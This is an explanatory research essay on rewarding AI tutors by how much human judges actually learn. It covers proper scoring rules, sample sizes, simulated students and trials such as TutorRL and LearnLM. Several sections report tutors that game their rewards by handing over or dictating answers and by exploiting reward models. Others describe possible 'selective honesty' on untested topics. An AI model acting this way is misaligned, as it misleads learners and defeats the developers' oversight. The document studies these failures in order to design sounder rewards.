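The simplest way to mark the judge is to count right answers, but this gives a judge who is 51% sure that a compound is toxic the same score as one who is 99% sure. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, argue that this kind of marking encourages language models to guess with too much confidence. A tutor rewarded by the same marking would have no reason to teach the judge when to be unsure.

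The alternative is to ask the judge for probabilities and mark them with a proper scoring rule, under which people get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. One such rule is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability the judge gave the right answer. The score is zero if that probability was 1 and negative otherwise.

Suppose that before the lesson the judge gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on every question, for a score of ln 0.6 = −0.51. Lesson A raises the probability to 0.8, so the score rises to −0.22 and the tutor earns +0.29. Lesson B makes the judge very sure of everything. The judge now puts 0.95 on the right answer for 60% of the questions and only 0.05 on it for the rest. The average score is

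0.6 × ln 0.95 + 0.4 × ln 0.05 = −1.23

and the tutor's reward is −0.72.

Counting right answers would also have penalised lesson B here, but it would have given lesson A no reward, because the judge already leaned toward the right answer every time. With a more realistic judge, the count wouldn't reflect the harm done by lesson B either. Suppose the judge's favoured answer is right on 60% of questions, and the judge gives it a probability of 60% each time. Lesson B raises that probability to 95% without changing any of the judge's answers, so the number of right answers stays the same.

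| Way of scoring | Before lesson B | After lesson B | Tutor's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of right answers | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Average probability given to the right answer | 0.52 | 0.59 | +0.07 |
| Log score | −0.67 | −1.23 | −0.56 |
| Brier score, with the sign reversed | −0.24 | −0.36 | −0.12 |

The rule in the second row is not a proper scoring rule, and it rewards the tutor for making the judge overconfident. The Brier score in the last row is proper. It is the squared distance between the stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

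The log score has no lower limit. A judge who gives the right answer a probability of 0.001 scores −6.9, which cancels lesson A's gain on 22 other questions, and a judge who gives it zero scores minus infinity. For this reason, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend the Brier score in practice, though they write their mathematics with log scores. For the drug judge, however, the log score separates a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk much more sharply than the Brier score does. A sensible compromise might be to keep the log score but set a fixed limit on how extreme the judge's stated probabilities can be.

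The log score can also make a deliberately wrong answer score better than an honest one if the person or model being marked chooses which answer to give. Damani and colleagues considered adding it to a reward of one point for a right answer. A model that gives its best answer and honestly states 50% confidence would then have an expected reward of 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19. It would get exactly zero by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence in it. With the Brier score, the honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.25 and the deliberate mistake still gets zero. In the drug test, the judge can't choose an easy wrong answer because it has to estimate the risk of every compound.

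Damani and colleagues used the Brier version of this reward to train a model to answer questions. It was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 63.0% for a model rewarded only for whether its answers were right. But the typical gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 3 percentage points, compared with 37 for the other model. Scoring probabilities can therefore work in training with almost no loss of accuracy, at least when the model being trained states the probabilities itself.

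A human judge needs a reason to state probabilities carefully, so developers would probably have to pay the judge by the same score. They would also have to teach judges what the numbers mean. If judges answer on a slider from "guessing" to "certain", rescaling their answers to run from 0 to 1 does not make them probabilities.

### Who writes the questions, and how far should they be from the lesson?

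Whoever writes the test can make a lesson look better than it is. Education researchers often write their own tests for the teaching methods they study, and these tests tend to show larger benefits than independent ones. *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, which analyses answers to individual questions from 30 studies, puts the difference at 0.24 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 60th percentile. Differences in how the benefit varied from question to question accounted for part of this gap, leaving 0.15 standard deviations unexplained. An independent test can make a lesson look worse than it is if it includes little of what the lesson covered.

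A laboratory with no stake in the outcome could choose the compounds for the drug tutor. It would have to keep replacing them, because a tutor that trains on the same few hundred compounds for long enough can learn which facts raise its reward and teach only those.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) sets out a protocol for the other choices. It tests how well people who have used AI to check claims later judge new claims without it. Trattner sorts the new claims by their distance from the ones people practised on. For the drug judge, a near question might be about another compound with the ring from the lesson, an intermediate one about a compound that damages the liver in some other way, and a far one about a drug that harms the heart. If the test contains only near questions, the tutor can do well by having the judge memorise one rule, but if it contains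 only far ones, even a good lesson may have no measurable effect. The right mix depends on what the judge will have to assess.

The same goes for permitted aids. If judges will have a toxicity database at work, they should have it in the tests before and after the lesson. They must not have the tutor or another AI system that could do the same job, and researchers have to check for this in a remote study. Trattner suggests holding the later test 7 to 14 days after the lesson, so that it measures more than what is fresh in people's minds.

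### What people keep, and what the tool adds

Trattner defines two quantities that are easy to confuse. The Epistemic Transfer Effect is the effect of past practice on later unaided judgement:

transfer effect = later accuracy after one kind of practice − later accuracy after another

Both groups take the later test without the AI, with the same delay, the same aids and the same kinds of question. The Tool-Removal Cost compares performance with and without the AI right after practice:

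removal cost = accuracy with the tool − accuracy without it

For this comparison, researchers decide at random who has the tool on which question.

The transfer effect depends on the comparison group. In Trattner's invented example, people later score 70% after practising with AI, 70% after practising the same task without AI, and 60% after spending the time on something unrelated. The transfer effect is zero compared with ordinary practice but 10 points compared with no practice. If the removal cost is 20 points, the tool helps people a lot while they have it, and they learn as much by practising with it as without it.

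A tutor's reward should be based on the transfer effect, not the removal cost, because the tutor could raise the removal cost by making the judge worse. A judge who scores 90% with the tutor and 70% without has a removal cost of 20 points. If a bad lesson lowers the score without the tutor to 50%, the removal cost rises to 40 points. The removal cost is still worth measuring, as long as developers report both scores and not just the difference, because it shows how far they can rely on a judge who has no tutor.

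During training, developers would naturally compare a lesson with another lesson on the same topic. Before relying on the finished tutor, they would also want to compare it with an hour of ordinary practice, such as working through compounds with the laboratory's answers at the back. If judges learn as much from the practice, the tutor adds risk without any benefit.

Trattner's study of health claims illustrates the difficulties. In it, 552 American adults practised on ten claims each. One group saw the AI's verdict first, one had to judge the evidence before seeing the verdict, and one practised with sources. People in the first two groups then judged four new claims with the AI and four without. Accuracy fell from 88.6% with the AI to 69.2% without it in the group that had seen the verdict first, and from 92.1% to 64.3% in the group that had judged the evidence first. Removing the AI seems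 to have caused these drops, but the questions with the AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the difference.

About eight days later, 474 people returned and judged 16 new claims without the AI. People who had been made to think first did no better than those who had seen the verdict first, and possibly a little worse. The AI's verdicts were always correct, so the study didn't test whether either group would have learned to catch a mistaken adviser.

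### What does the reward cost?

Suppose two lessons differ by five percentage points in how accurate they leave the judge. When accuracy is near 50%, a single right-or-wrong answer has a variance of 0.25. With n independent answers per lesson, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.25/n + 0.25/n) = √(0.5/n)

For five points to equal two standard errors, this has to be 0.025, which requires 800 answers per lesson.

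Even 800 answers is an optimistic figure, because the measured difference will fall short of two standard errors about half the time by chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for how many answers are needed to detect a real difference 80% of the time, which here is about 1,570 per lesson.

If 40 judges answer 20 questions each, the answers aren't independent either, since a judge who is good at one question is probably good at others. With a correlation of 0.1 between answers from the same judge, the variance is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large as if the answers were independent. The developers would then need 116 judges per lesson instead of 40 for the original two standard errors. Questions that resemble each other cause the same problem. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the true standard error was about three times the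 naive one, which would multiply the number of answers needed by nine. Treating answers as independent is a common mistake. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the usual methods of testing language models report standard errors 40–60% too small.

In Trattner's example, the 474 people who returned gave about 2,500 answers per group, three times the 800 in the simple calculation. The researchers still could not tell whether the first two groups were within five points of each other.

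Developers need fewer answers if both groups get the same questions, because an unusually hard question then lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference between them. They can also ask judges for probabilities, since a stated 60% contains more information than a single guess. In one of Miller's examples, using a model's probabilities instead of its individual answers removes two thirds of the variance. If a judge's stated probabilities worked as well, developers would need about 270 answers instead of 800.

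Training doesn't need this much precision for every lesson, since random errors average out over thousands of lessons. But even a modest run of 100 steps with 64 lessons per step would take 6,400 lessons. With only one judge per lesson, developers would need 6,400 people who know some science but nothing about liver toxicity, and they couldn't use anyone twice on the same topic because judges can't unlearn the first lesson. With a one-week delay before each test, the 100 steps would take almost two years, unless developers kept training on old lessons while they waited for new results.

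The reward is also a single number for an hour of teaching. If the judge improves by four points, developers can't tell from that number whether a worked example helped or a digression hurt. This is the credit assignment problem, and *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between two ways of scoring the tutor. Scoring each message provides much more feedback for training, but those scores are easier to exploit. Scoring only the final result is closer to what developers want but much noisier.

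These difficulties probably help explain why there is so little evidence. Adak and colleagues coded 88 studies of AI tutoring. Ten measured whether people learned anything, and only one tested transfer or delayed retention.

### Can a simulated judge take the test?

A language model can play the judge for a fraction of what a person would cost. It can take thousands of lessons in parallel, forget each one completely, and answer the same question 16 times without fatigue. It can also take two lessons from exactly the same starting point, which no person can do.

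The difficulty is that a capable model usually knows the subject already and has to pretend otherwise. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) tested seven models playing students who had made a particular mistake. Each model was given feedback about that mistake, given feedback about a different mistake, or told only that the answer was wrong. On arithmetic problems, a large Llama model switched to the right answer 91% of the time after feedback about its mistake, 89% after feedback about a different one, and 73% when told only that it was wrong. A small Qwen model switched at nearly the same rate in all three cases (94%, 93% and 92%). The models seem to have responded to any criticism by dropping the pretence and solving the problem.

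A tutor trained against such a student would earn almost as much reward for explaining the wrong thing as for explaining the right one. Do and colleagues could partly fix this by training the simulators to change their answers only when the feedback addressed the mistake.

Simulated pupils seem more likely to show knowledge they aren't supposed to have when the conversation is long. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, took cases in which a simulated pupil had already done this and put the teacher's question to several models again. On subtraction problems, the model behind the original pupil went beyond its assigned knowledge in 62% of cases when it saw only the question, and in 70–90% when it also saw some version of the earlier conversation. Because they selected cases where the pupil had already gone beyond its assigned knowledge, the figures don't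 show how often this happens overall. But because a lesson is a long conversation, testing the simulator with single questions would make it look more reliable than it is.

Simulated students have also done poorly when compared with real ones. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) used real mathematics tutoring sessions to test how well models predict what a student will write next. When the real student made a mistake, GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt made the same mistake 2% of the time. The best of four models that the researchers had trained on real sessions did so 8% of the time. One person's exact mistake is hard to predict, and a simulator that misses it might still get the overall pattern of mistakes right. But a tutor learns to correct its simulated students' mistakes, which may not be the ones people make.

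Training simulators on real people's records is a promising response. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for 60 learners of chess, English writing and mathematics. They first trained a model on many learners together and then adapted it to each individual, because most learners leave few records (the median English learner had written three essays). The chess simulators chose the same move as the real player 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 in the same role.

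Yang and colleagues also measured how well each simulator responds to guidance, but their measure rewards obedience, which is a problem for simulating judges. In chess, another language model wrote advice pointing to the best move, and a simulator scored well if it then chose that move. The real players never saw this advice. A simulator that obeyed every instruction would get a perfect score, and theirs reached 91%. An obedient simulator may be fine for a chess coach whose advice comes from a strong engine, but a simulated judge that believes everything it hears would be useless for finding out which lessons mislead people.

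Macina and colleagues use a weak model as the student and let it make its own mistakes, so it doesn't have to pretend to be ignorant. It has little or no hidden expertise to fall back on. But it has no lasting memory, so anything it learns has to be in the conversation. The student can copy the tutor's words if they stay there during the test. If the researchers hide them, it loses even the explanations a person would have remembered. Neither test can measure what a judge would retain after a week.

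*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a simulated learner is only valid if its designers specify what it can access and how teaching should change it. The second requirement is especially hard to meet when the learner is a judge, because the designers would have to know how a person who knows some science reacts to a good lesson on liver toxicity and to a bad but persuasive one, which is much of what they wanted to learn from the simulator.

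### Predicting the score instead

The other way to save money is to copy ordinary RLHF. Developers could teach a few thousand real judges, record how much each one improved, and fit a reward model that predicts the improvement from the text of the lesson. The tutor would then train with those predictions as its reward.

A reward model like this would at least predict the right quantity, and random errors in it would do limited harm. Suppose the amount that lessons teach has a standard deviation of five points, and the prediction errors have the same standard deviation and are unrelated to quality. The lesson with the highest predicted score out of 100 would then appear to be about 18 points better than average. It would actually be about 9 points better, which is still a worthwhile gain.

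Systematic errors are more dangerous. If lessons with many worked examples happened to get high scores in the original data, the tutor can add worked examples until they no longer teach anything, and the predicted score may keep rising. Training also makes the lessons less and less like the ones the real judges took, and nobody has checked the predictions for these new lessons. Scarlatos and colleagues similarly warn that a student simulator trained on automatic measures of realism can learn to exploit errors in those measures.

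Simulated judges and reward models therefore both bring back a proxy that the tutor can learn to exploit, although either is probably harder to fool with a false lesson than a judge who has no answer key. Developers could limit the damage by teaching and testing some real judges throughout training, and stopping training or refitting the proxy when the real scores no longer rise with the simulated or predicted ones. Each comparison would take 800 or more answers, so they could do this a few times in a run but not at every step.

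## What have tutors trained on student results learned to do?

Several research groups have rewarded a tutor for what its student can do, using language models as students. The tutor can earn this reward by teaching the subject or by giving away the answer, and how much it learns to do each depends on what the student can see during the test.

### Explanations that make the solution likely

The Japanese company Sakana AI shows its teacher model the problem and the solution, so the model only has to write an explanation that connects them. Sakana AI compares the model to human teachers, who don't need to rediscover a theorem before they explain it.

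Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, build the reward from two terms. For the first, a student model reads the problem and the explanation, and the researchers record the probability it gives to each token of the correct solution:

understanding = average log-probability + 0.01 × lowest log-probability

This is close to the log score, applied to each token. The small second part ensures that a single token to which the student gives a very low probability still counts, even in a long and otherwise easy solution.

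A teacher could raise this term by copying the solution into the explanation, because language models readily repeat what they have just read. The other term therefore penalises steps that only make sense to someone who already has the answer. At each token of the explanation, it compares the teacher's predictions for that token, made with the solution in view, with the student's predictions, made without it. The gap between them is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, which is zero when they are identical:

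leap = average divergence + 0.01 × largest divergence

reward = understanding − 3 × leap

In an invented example, a copied solution scores −0.1 for understanding and 0.8 for leap, while a step-by-step explanation scores −0.4 and 0.2. The copied solution scores higher on understanding alone, but its full reward is −2.5, lower than the explanation's −1.0.

Cetin and colleagues trained a teacher with seven billion parameters, then had it explain about 17,000 math and coding problems. They fine-tuned new students on the explanations and gave them three exams in math and science. They compared these students with others trained on cleaned-up versions of DeepSeek R1's reasoning about the same problems. R1 has 671 billion parameters.

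| Student | Before training | After R1's reasoning | After the teacher's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 39.2% | 46.6% | 49.5% |
| 32 billion parameters | 53.2% | 71.5% | 73.2% |

The lead over R1 is uncertain because one of the examinations has only 30 problems and each student attempted each problem once. In both rows, solving one more problem on that examination accounts for more than a third of the lead. But even matching R1 is impressive for such a small teacher.

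The penalty for leaps was essential. When the researchers removed it, the teacher learned to repeat the solution as its explanation. Students trained on these explanations scored 34.1%, lower than before they had any lessons.

They also tested whether the reward tracks good teaching. Before the reinforcement learning, they had the teacher write 16 explanations of every problem, ranked them by reward, and trained a separate student on the explanations at each rank. Students trained on higher-ranked explanations tended to score higher (correlation above 0.89). This is good evidence that the reward tracks good teaching, at least for explanations written before the teacher was trained to maximise it.

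The reward is based on the same problem the teacher explains, with the explanation in front of the student, rather than on held-out questions. New problems appeared only in the final examinations. The teacher also needs a known solution to every problem it explains, which Cetin and colleagues list as a limitation.

In a smaller experiment for *WST*, Ge, Li and Huang (2025) had a small model write instructions for a larger student model and rewarded it for how much the student's answers improved over the average of ten unaided attempts. The trained model's instructions mostly helped. Instructions from a stronger model without this training sometimes made the student's answers slightly worse, which fits Shi and colleagues' finding that solving problems and passing on the knowledge are distinct abilities.

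### Retesting the student on the same problem

Sakana's teacher writes a single text. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) describes TutorRL, a tutor that instead holds a conversation of up to 16 turns with a student model about a mathematics problem. The student then tries the problem again several times with the whole conversation still in view. If the tutor has stated the answer, the student only needs to copy it.

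The researchers therefore had another language model check each conversation for giving away the solution and for unhelpful teaching. The reward is

reward = share of the student's attempts that are right − λ (if any check fails)

where λ is a penalty that the developers choose. Giving away the answer pays whenever it raises the student's success rate by more than λ. If it takes the student from 60% to 100%, for example, a penalty of 0.3 is too small to deter it and a penalty of 0.5 is enough.

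| Penalty λ | Rise in the student's success rate | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained tutor | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 points | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 points | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

The tutor trained with no penalty learned to give students the answer. Some tutors with a low penalty also reduced the problem to fragments such as "2+3=?", which leave the student almost nothing to work out. The tutor with no penalty had the biggest gain in the table, but nobody can tell from this test how much of that gain was learning.

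A penalty of 1 or more should remove the incentive to give away answers, because doing so can't raise the success rate by more than 100 percentage points. Yet tutors trained with those penalties still gave away 5% to 18% of solutions. Training may have stopped too early, or the model that checked conversations during training may have missed cases that a different model caught in the final test.

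These percentages also depend heavily on what counts as giving the solution away. Macina and colleagues later tested TutorRL with stricter rules and found that it gave away the solution in 83% of conversations. The untrained model it started from did so in 93%, up from the 29% reported for that model in the original paper. The penalty had taught the tutor to avoid giveaways that its own checker could detect, but had done much less to reduce those counted under stricter rules.

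### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

Macina and colleagues changed the test so that telling the student the answer would no longer help. Their student is tested on a similar problem and sees only its own side of the conversation. If the lesson was about finding the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, the test problem might be to find the same sum for 34,034. The answers are 53 and 50, so a student who memorised the first would get the second wrong.

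A language model with access to the correct answer also applies two pass-or-fail checks, which the researchers call gates. To pass the first, the tutor must say only correct things and leave no student mistake uncorrected. To pass the second, it must not give away the solution. It may not state the answer before the student does, name the key method before the student has tried anything, or lay out all the steps. Naming the method in a question, such as asking what the student gets by factoring out x, also counts as giving it away.

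Let b be the student's success rate before the lesson and a the rate after it. The learning gain is

Δ = (a − b) / (1 − b) if the student improved, and a − b otherwise

and the tutor's reward is

- Δ × γ if both gates pass and the student improved
- Δ if both gates pass and the student did not improve
- −0.2 if either gate fails

The factor γ is 1 for a concise tutor and shrinks when the tutor's messages or private reasoning exceed a set length. If every message is twice the allowed length, γ is one half. Suppose the student solves the test problem in 4 of 16 attempts before the lesson and 10 of 16 after it. The gain is 0.375 / 0.75 = 0.5, so a concise tutor receives a reward of 0.5. If the tutor named the formula too early in an otherwise identical lesson, it would receive −0.2.

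TutorRL also tried a fixed penalty for any conversation that failed a check. That tutor raised the student's success by only 12.6 points, barely more than an untrained tutor did, because it could no longer use the easiest way to do well on the test. In Macina and colleagues' design, the tutor gains little by doing what the gates forbid. The researchers used the same settings for four tutors with 4 to 27 billion parameters and didn't have to tune a penalty for each.

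### A habit that costs nothing

The researchers retrained the smallest tutor with one part of the design missing at a time to find out which parts mattered. The last column shows how often a separate scoring model scored the tutor's message higher than what a human teacher had written at the same point in a recorded lesson.

| Version | Learning gain | Handed over the solution | Preferred to the human teacher |
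|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| With the tutor's words visible in the test | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| Tested on the same problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

The 13% figure is unreliable. In that version, the tutor sometimes ran out of room while reasoning, so 27% of its messages reached the student empty and couldn't reveal anything.

The learning gains are practically identical, given a margin of error of about 0.04 on each, but the tutor gave away the solution about twice as often without the gates. Testing on a new problem was not enough to discourage this. They write that training does not remove a behavior that carries no penalty.

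The training algorithm explains why. For each problem, it runs 16 lessons and makes the tutor more likely to repeat what it did in those with the highest rewards. If telling and questioning earn the same reward on average, the algorithm favours neither, so a tutor that starts out telling continues to do so. Language models do start out telling. One of the untrained models in the study gave away the solution in 98% of lessons, and training with the gates reduced this to 32%.

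Hiding the tutor's words also left a way around the test. During development, some tutors told the student the answer and asked the student to repeat it. The student's words weren't hidden, so the answer remained visible. The researchers added a rule against dictating what the student should say.

The result may depend partly on the student. Macina and colleagues' student is frozen, meaning its weights never change, and it seems to gain about 0.24 whether it works out a solution or copies one. People may learn less when they are told the answer, as may have happened to students with an unrestricted chatbot in Bastani and colleagues' study. With human judges, a held-out reward might therefore be enough by itself to discourage the tutor from giving answers, and the gates would matter less.

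False statements are harder to remove. If the drug tutor says something wrong about kidneys and all the test questions are about livers, the error doesn't lower the tutor's reward, so training does not discourage it. Macina and colleagues could use a gate for such errors because their checker had the answer to every problem and school mathematics is easy to verify. The drug tutor's developers may have no such checker.

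The evidence that the gates improved the teaching is also indirect. The student's results showed no difference between the versions, so the case for the full design depends on how other language models rated the lessons. Those ratings are a form of approval, although from models the tutor wasn't teaching. The researchers trained each version only once, at one size, and say the comparison shows which habits each part affects but does not establish that every part is necessary.

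### Why the tutor stopped asking for independent work

Macina and colleagues did not tell the tutor which teaching methods to use, so the methods it used after training indicate what the reward favours. They compared their largest tutor with the same model before training, in lessons with a different simulated student. Explanations fell from 18.5% of the tutor's moves to 3.9%, and supplied answers fell from 15.5% to 2.2%, as expected from the gates. Guiding questions rose from 23% to 41%. Requests for the student to justify an answer rose from 9% to 22%, although the reward does not explicitly include them.

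In one lesson, Katie's sequence added two each time and Tom's doubled, and the student had to decide which was arithmetic. The untrained model explained the difference and told the student which box to tick. The trained tutor asked what the key difference was, and the student explained it correctly. Asking makes sense under the new test, because only the student's own sentences carry over from the lesson.

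After training, the tutor never gradually withdrew its help and asked students to work alone, as good teachers do. The researchers attribute this to the length of the lesson. Each conversation covers one problem and ends with a test, so the tutor is never rewarded for a habit whose benefits appear over many problems.

Suppose that making a student work alone lowers their success on the next problem by two points but raises it by five points on each of the four after that. A tutor that does this loses two points if it is rewarded only for the next problem, but gains 18 if it is rewarded for all five.

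This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training the same tutor on longer lessons. Longer lessons might not be enough, because a frozen student can't become more independent from one conversation to the next. Cetin and colleagues suggest training the teacher and the student together, so that the explanations can adapt as the student learns.

Judges need the kind of practice that this tutor dropped. The drug judge has to assess compounds without help, possibly for months. A tutor that asks good questions at every step could leave the judge dependent on being asked, and a reward based on one test right after a short lesson might not reflect this dependence.

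### What has happened with human learners?

Nobody has shown that any of these tutors can teach people. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues say that their method has not been validated with real students, and Macina and colleagues treat transfer to human learners as a separate question. The studies with people tested tutors trained in different ways, so it matters how each one was trained.

Yang and colleagues came fairly close to this by training a chess tutor with a simulated player. The simulated player reads the tutor's advice and chooses a new move, and the tutor's reward depends on how good that move is. Competitive chess players then rated the advice without knowing which tutor had written it. They rated this tutor higher on accuracy, teaching quality and fit to the student than one without the training and one trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student. But nobody measured whether the advice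 made anyone better at chess.

#### Choosing the next problem in Taipei

The best evidence from human students concerns a narrower decision, the order of practice problems. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools. All the students had the same chatbot, instructed to withhold answers until a student had made a real effort. The researchers randomly assigned half the students to a fixed sequence of problems and the other half to a sequence chosen by an algorithm.

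The algorithm estimates each student's starting level, highest attainable level and speed of learning. It updates these estimates after each problem, using a language model's count of the student's serious attempts and its assessment of their conversations with the chatbot. It then simulates many sequences of easier and harder problems and assigns the first problem from the sequence with the best predicted outcome.

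On a written exam taken without AI, the students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student to about the 56th percentile. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 participants and leaves out, among others, students who dropped out or whom the researchers flagged for cheating. Dropout rates did not differ significantly between the groups.

Here, a system that optimised for predicted learning improved real learning, as measured by an exam that external graders marked, which is encouraging for the general approach. However, the algorithm chose only the difficulty of the next problem, from four levels. It never wrote anything to the students, so it could not give a misleading explanation or reveal an answer. The chatbot could do both, but nobody trained it on the students' results.

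#### LearnLM in British classrooms

LearnLM is a version of Google's Gemini model adapted for teaching. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools, who worked through short mathematics units on the learning platform Eedi. Some received prewritten hints when they made a mistake. The others had online chats, each randomly assigned either to a human tutor or to LearnLM, which drafted messages for a human tutor to approve.

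| Support after a mistake | Right on a second try at the same question | Right on the first question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|
| Prewritten hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, supervised by a human tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The difference between the two columns supports testing learners on something new. Human tutors beat the hints by 26 points on the question that pupils had just discussed, but by less than five on the next unit.

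LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 points on the next unit (95% interval −1.4 to +12.4), and the researchers put the chance that it really was better at 93.6%. A single multiple-choice question is a weak measure of transfer, and because the same pupils switched between the two kinds of tutoring, the trial can't show the effect of months with either.

The trial also tested LearnLM working with supervisors, not on its own. The supervisors approved about three quarters of its 3,617 drafts with little or no change and rewrote the rest. They found only five factual errors. The platform also gave LearnLM the misconception behind each wrong answer, so the trial left out much of the diagnosis a tutor would normally have to do.

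The trial also does not test rewards based on learning. *LearnLM* (2024) describes how Google trained an earlier version. Raters judged the model's messages against instructions such as "do not give away the answer", and a reward model learned to predict their judgements. LearnLM was therefore trained on approval, but from people it was not teaching. Such raters know school mathematics well, so LearnLM's success fits the earlier suggestion that knowledgeable outsiders can judge a lesson reasonably well.

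In Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' tests, a LearnLM model from about the same generation raised the simulated student's success on the same problem by only 4.3 points, less than almost any other tutor they tried. It also gave away fewer than 1% of solutions. Someone choosing a tutor by the simulated student's results would have rejected it. The classroom trial used a different test and had human supervisors, so this is only weak evidence that simulated results are a poor predictor of how well a tutor teaches people.

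The supervisors' edits also suggest that a simulated student can't teach a tutor when to move on. Their most common reason for changing a draft, in 44% of edits, was to adjust the pace before a pupil lost patience. LearnLM would keep asking why an answer was right after the pupil had found it, and one tutor described a typical reply as "I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" Macina and colleagues' tutor trained with a simulated student that never gets bored or leaves, and it learned to ask for justification more than twice as often.

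#### Explanations that models liked and people did not learn from

Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tried to teach people a strategy for finding faults. If any one of eight parts in an electrical circuit might be broken, the best first test splits them into two groups of four, because either result eliminates half of them. That test gives one bit of information, while a test that separates one part from the other seven gives about 0.54 bits on average. The strategy also works for finding a blockage in water pipes or a number in an ordered list, so the researchers could test whether people applied it from one kind of problem to another.

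A program learned the strategy as a set of logical rules, and language models turned the rules into explanations. Three language models, two of which had also written explanations, scored the candidates. The researchers checked the top-scoring quarter for mistakes and picked from those. In the trial, 62 people learned with these explanations, 42 with brief ones written by experts, and 40 with only feedback on their answers. Everyone then chose the first test in 15 new problems, five of each kind.

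The three groups did not differ significantly on any kind of problem. With groups this small, the study had a good chance of detecting only a fairly large benefit, of roughly 0.6 standard deviations, and could easily have missed one as small as the gain in Taipei. Among people who did well on their first problem, those with the expert explanations did much better on circuits than either of the other groups, but Ai and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance.

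The scoring models also scored the new explanations higher than handwritten ones that had helped people learn in earlier studies. Ai and colleagues suspect that the models gave higher scores to thorough, well-organised text, whereas people needed the main rule in a few words.

Ordinary commercial and open-weight models wrote these explanations by following instructions, without training on learners' results, and selection relied on the approval of models and experts. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a held-out reward would work. But it weakens the other evidence for Macina and colleagues' tutor, whose high marks for teaching also came from language models.

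Adak and colleagues similarly conclude from the wider literature that AI tutors can improve people's learning, but that the benefit depends on how the teaching is structured, how engaged the learners are and how researchers measure learning.

### Students who never had to judge their tutor

The learners in these experiments were only students. Nobody asked them to judge the tutor's own answers, so no experiment measured their false acceptance rate after the lessons. Learning to solve a problem would probably help them judge answers to it, but solving problems and judging answers are different skills. Zhou's judge accepted most of the wrong answers it saw, although it could solve nearly all the problems itself.

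A tutor trained on Macina and colleagues' reward could therefore produce a student who solves new problems well but still accepts whatever the tutor says. The gates and the test would not detect this, because the student never sees a wrong answer from the tutor after the lesson. Developers who want to train a judge would have to include such answers in the test, as in the mix of right and wrong verdicts described earlier, so that the tutor gets a lower reward when the student trusts it too much.

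## Does success on checkable questions carry over to questions nobody can check?

A held-out reward requires questions with known answers, but judges most need a tutor's help on questions whose answers aren't known. For example, a laboratory can measure whether a compound kills liver cells, but it can't yet measure whether the compound will cause a rare cancer in two decades. Developers who train the drug tutor on liver results have to hope that it will also teach well about cancer.

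In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call the easier task a training proxy. They point out that developers who can't mark the real task can't directly measure whether training on the proxy has carried over to it.

### How good test results could mislead

The judge may have learned a shortcut that works only on the test questions. For example, the toxic compounds in the laboratory's records might be heavier than the safe ones because of the projects companies chose to test. Teaching the judge to distrust heavy molecules would then raise its score on new compounds from the same records, but would not help with compounds from elsewhere.

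A second possibility is selective honesty, in which the tutor is accurate on topics that developers are likely to test and careless or misleading on the rest. This can happen without the tutor planning it, because training doesn't correct mistakes on topics the tests don't cover, as with the earlier error about kidneys.

The lesson may also be true but unhelpful. If slow cancers arise through a different mechanism, a judge who understands liver damage may know nothing useful about them yet feel just as confident. Scoring the judge's probabilities discourages overconfidence only on questions that someone marks.

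Testing compounds from many sources would catch the shortcut. Hiding which topics will come up would discourage selective honesty, at least among topics that developers can test. Neither measure would give the judge knowledge about cancer that the lessons leave out.

It may be hard to tell whether a false lesson about cancer comes from selective honesty or from ignorance. Anthropic's research on honesty faced the same problem, since a model's false statement could be a lie or a mistake. One of its checks was to remove the pressure to lie and see whether the model then told the truth. Developers could similarly ask the tutor about cancer outside any lesson. If it answers correctly there but teaches something false, ignorance doesn't explain the false lesson.

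### No reward for falsehood, but no penalty either

Even on topics without an answer key, a held-out reward has an advantage over an approval reward.

| The tutor convinces the judge of | Approval reward | Held-out reward |
|---|---|---|
| A falsehood about livers, which the test covers | Rises | Falls |
| A falsehood about cancer, which the test never covers | Rises | Stays the same |

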